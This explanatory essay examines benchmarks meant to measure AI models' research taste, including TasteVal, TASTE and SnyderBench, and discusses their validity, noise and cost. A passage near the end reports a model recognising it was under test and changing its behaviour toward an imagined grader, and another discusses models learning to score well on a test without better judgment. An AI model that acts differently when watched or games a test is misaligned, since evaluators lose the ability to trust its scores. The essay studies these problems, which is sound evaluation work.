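The conflict arises partly because the comparisons involve different models. Fable 5 has no TasteVal score, and Sol trailed the human baseline on both TasteVal and InnovationEval. But Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored above the experts on TasteVal and still fell short of the held-back method.

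The human baselines also differ. TasteVal's experts had 40 GPU-hours and worked in an unfamiliar format. Owen and Bye compared their agents with a published method they chose because it was an advance, so a model could be better than a typical researcher and still fail.

#### Different skills

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about TastyBench, divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal tests tactical taste, and models do well on it. SnyderBench compares the two most cleanly, because it used the same models, field and graders for questions (strategic) and designs (tactical). Models improved much more at designs than at questions.

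If the skills are separate, a single score for research judgment will be misleading. *Measuring what Matters* recommends measuring the components of an ability separately. *Holonic Science* goes further and proposes breaking research into tasks small enough for a model to execute, testing each one and combining the results. Each test would be easier to interpret, but the tests would probably miss decisions about how the parts fit together, such as when to give up on one part and start another.

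#### Different standards

Even if judgment is one ability, an expert's preference and a measured result can rank the same choices differently. In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, the scores reviewers gave an idea before anyone tried it were only weakly related to the scores it received afterwards. TASTE and TasteVal could disagree for this reason alone.

Rediscovery tests have a similar problem. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, FIRE-Bench gives an agent the question and data behind a published study and compares its conclusions with the hidden findings, claim by claim. The best system averaged 46.7 out of 100 on a score that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the published ones it recovered, so the figure isn't a success rate. An agent can also lose points for a plausible conclusion that the original researchers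 didn't draw.

#### Different domains

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models judge machine-learning experiments well but AI safety research badly. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help.

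Models can beat people in AI safety when a benchmark scores the result, but they trail people on TASTE, where the standard is other researchers' opinion of a proposal. Having a score to improve explains more of this difference than the domain does. The comparison favors the agents, though, because it sets their strongest methods against a day's work by each person.

#### Noise

On TASTE, the uncertainty ranges for Fable 5's score and the human figure overlap. InnovationEval uses a single discovery, and TasteVal's interval for Opus 5.5 begins only slightly above the expert baseline. Noise could explain much of the size of these gaps, but probably not every gap, since the SnyderBench split between designs and questions appears across many models.

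The effect of reasoning effort also suggests that the tests measure different things. If more thinking improves judgment, scores should rise on every good test of it. Claude Opus 5.0 scored much higher on TasteVal with extra effort, but on TASTE only Fable 5 improved consistently. Extra thinking may help a model analyse results, which TASTE questions don't include.

### TasteVal and general ability

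Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each frontier model's compute multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single line accounts for 85% of the variation in the multiplier's logarithm, and two lines with a break at GPT-5.2 account for 95%. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 points after it.

We should expect a close fit if research judgment draws on general ability. Choosing experiments takes knowledge and reasoning, so a measure of judgment that reflected neither would be suspect. Desai and colleagues found that most tests of ability rank models similarly, so TasteVal is not unusual in this respect.

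TasteVal may instead be redundant, as the social intelligence test was. Given the published multipliers of the 17 frontier models, an R² of 0.95 implies that a model's multiplier is typically within about a third of the value the two lines predict from its index score. Some of this difference is noise, since each model has only six runs per task. Any talent for research that the index doesn't measure can therefore explain only a small part of the variation.

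The fit is weak evidence for either reading because two lines drawn against release date fit slightly better, with an R² of 0.96. Both the index and the multiplier have risen since 2023, and almost anything else that rose over the same period would fit well too. The change in slope shows that the relationship with the index is not fixed, but Jaffe and Sherburn found the break in the same data. Models with similar index scores but different multipliers would provide more useful evidence. If the model with the higher multiplier also did better in forked runs or on real projects, TasteVal would be measuring something the index doesn't.

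Even a redundant ranking can have a use, since an index score can't tell a lab how much experiment time a model would save.

### Optimisation or taste

The machine-learning researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have objected that compute efficiency on a fixed metric is optimisation, not taste. A TasteVal researcher receives a problem and a score, and has to raise the score quickly. An automatic search over training settings does the same, and few people would say it has taste. Much of what people admire in a researcher is the ability to judge whether a metric is worth improving or is the wrong one.

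Jaffe and Sherburn's own observations support part of the objection. They found no novel ideas or unexpected borrowing from other fields in the strongest submissions, and they attribute most of the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization". Progress may slow if further gains require deeper ideas. The compute multiplier also fell when they withheld the scoring rule, which would also support the objection, but the fall was not statistically significant.

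However, the more efficient TasteVal runs mostly combined published components, while the weaker ones mostly tuned existing recipes. Nanda's definition of research judgment includes choosing a combination, reading the result and deciding what to change. An evaluator could test how much of this judgment TasteVal rewards by having an automatic search procedure propose the experiments and calculating its multiplier. If that multiplier came close to those of the best models, the objection would be largely right.

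The dispute is partly about what to call the thing being measured. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test. For a multiplier of 2.30, "Opus 5.5 chooses experiments efficiently when the goal is given" is a much safer interpretation than "Opus 5.5 has more than twice an expert's taste".

Messick also described two threats to validity. A test can be too narrow; TasteVal, for example, leaves out the choice of problem. A test's scores can also depend on something irrelevant. TASTE models changed their answers with the order of the proposals, and TasteVal's human experts had to learn what a complete experiment description looked like.

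Jaffe and Sherburn also note that their tasks lack much of the messiness of frontier research. On a 16-factor scale from METR, they gave the tasks an average messiness of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But these are their own ratings, and they consider the missing factors among the most important. For example, none of the tasks requires coordinating with other agents in real time. The results could also make models look worse than they are, because the researchers did little to improve the scaffolds and spent far less on each model run than on each expert run.

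### When the measure becomes a target

Jaffe and Sherburn say frontier labs may not yet train models directly for experimental taste. If so, the rise in the multiplier is a by-product of general progress. Training a model on hundreds of similar tasks could raise its multiplier either by making it better at choosing experiments or by merely teaching it which tricks work in 40 hours on one GPU. Messick compares the unearned advantage in the second case to that of a musician whose sight-reading test uses a piece they already play well.

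A correlation that held before a lab trained on a method may not hold afterward, so evaluators would have to repeat the validation. The best protection is a second method that the lab did not train on. If the multiplier doubles but experts reading the model's logs see no improvement in its decisions, the model probably learned to score well on the test without gaining better judgment. Tong and colleagues trained a model on citations, and it became much better at predicting which paper would gather more citations, and also at predicting online attention, but neither result shows that it would choose better experiments.

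A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from one doing ordinary work. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.1 search 16 of its own TasteVal runs and 16 of GPT-6 Astra's for signs of this. In about half of its own runs, Fable 5.1 discussed a grader or verifier other than the scoring program. It often guessed how the grader would interpret an unclear rule and followed the stricter reading. In one run, it reasoned that "losing the score entirely would be worse than the modest gain".

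This caution probably lowered Fable 5.1's score slightly, though people usually worry that a test will make models look better. Because of it, the log also records choices the model might not make in a lab, where nobody could disqualify it. The search found no such remarks from Astra, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Logs from ordinary work, collected before anyone planned to score them, avoid most of this problem.

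### The missing validation study

Nobody has yet shown that a high score on one of these tests predicts success on real research projects. The little evidence available is discouraging. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to the expert baseline on TasteVal, but reviewers rejected both of the papers it produced for Kirgis and colleagues. Writing those papers also required skills that TasteVal doesn't test, such as deciding what would interest other researchers.

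A proper study would give the same models several judgment tests that use different methods, along with a coding test and an index of general ability. Each model would then carry out real projects, and experts would grade them without knowing which model did the work. The evaluator could correlate the scores, control for general ability, and see whether any judgment test still predicted the grades.

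Such a study would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a partial correlation of 0.3. Models from one company resemble each other, so the effective sample size would be smaller than the number of models tested. At Opus 5.5's price, running TasteVal on 30 models would cost about $400,000. Running five projects per model could add more than $700,000, since each project takes up to $3,000 in model credits and at least $1,900 of an expert's time.

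Smaller studies would still help. Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores, so the developer of a forced-choice test would only need to run it on some of the same models to check whether its results resemble those of a reasoning benchmark. Evaluators could also test people. Cronbach and Meehl suggest comparing groups that ought to differ, and a test that can't distinguish experienced researchers from beginners probably doesn't measure research judgment. Giving the same researchers both TASTE and TasteVal would show whether the two agree for people, who already have records on real projects.
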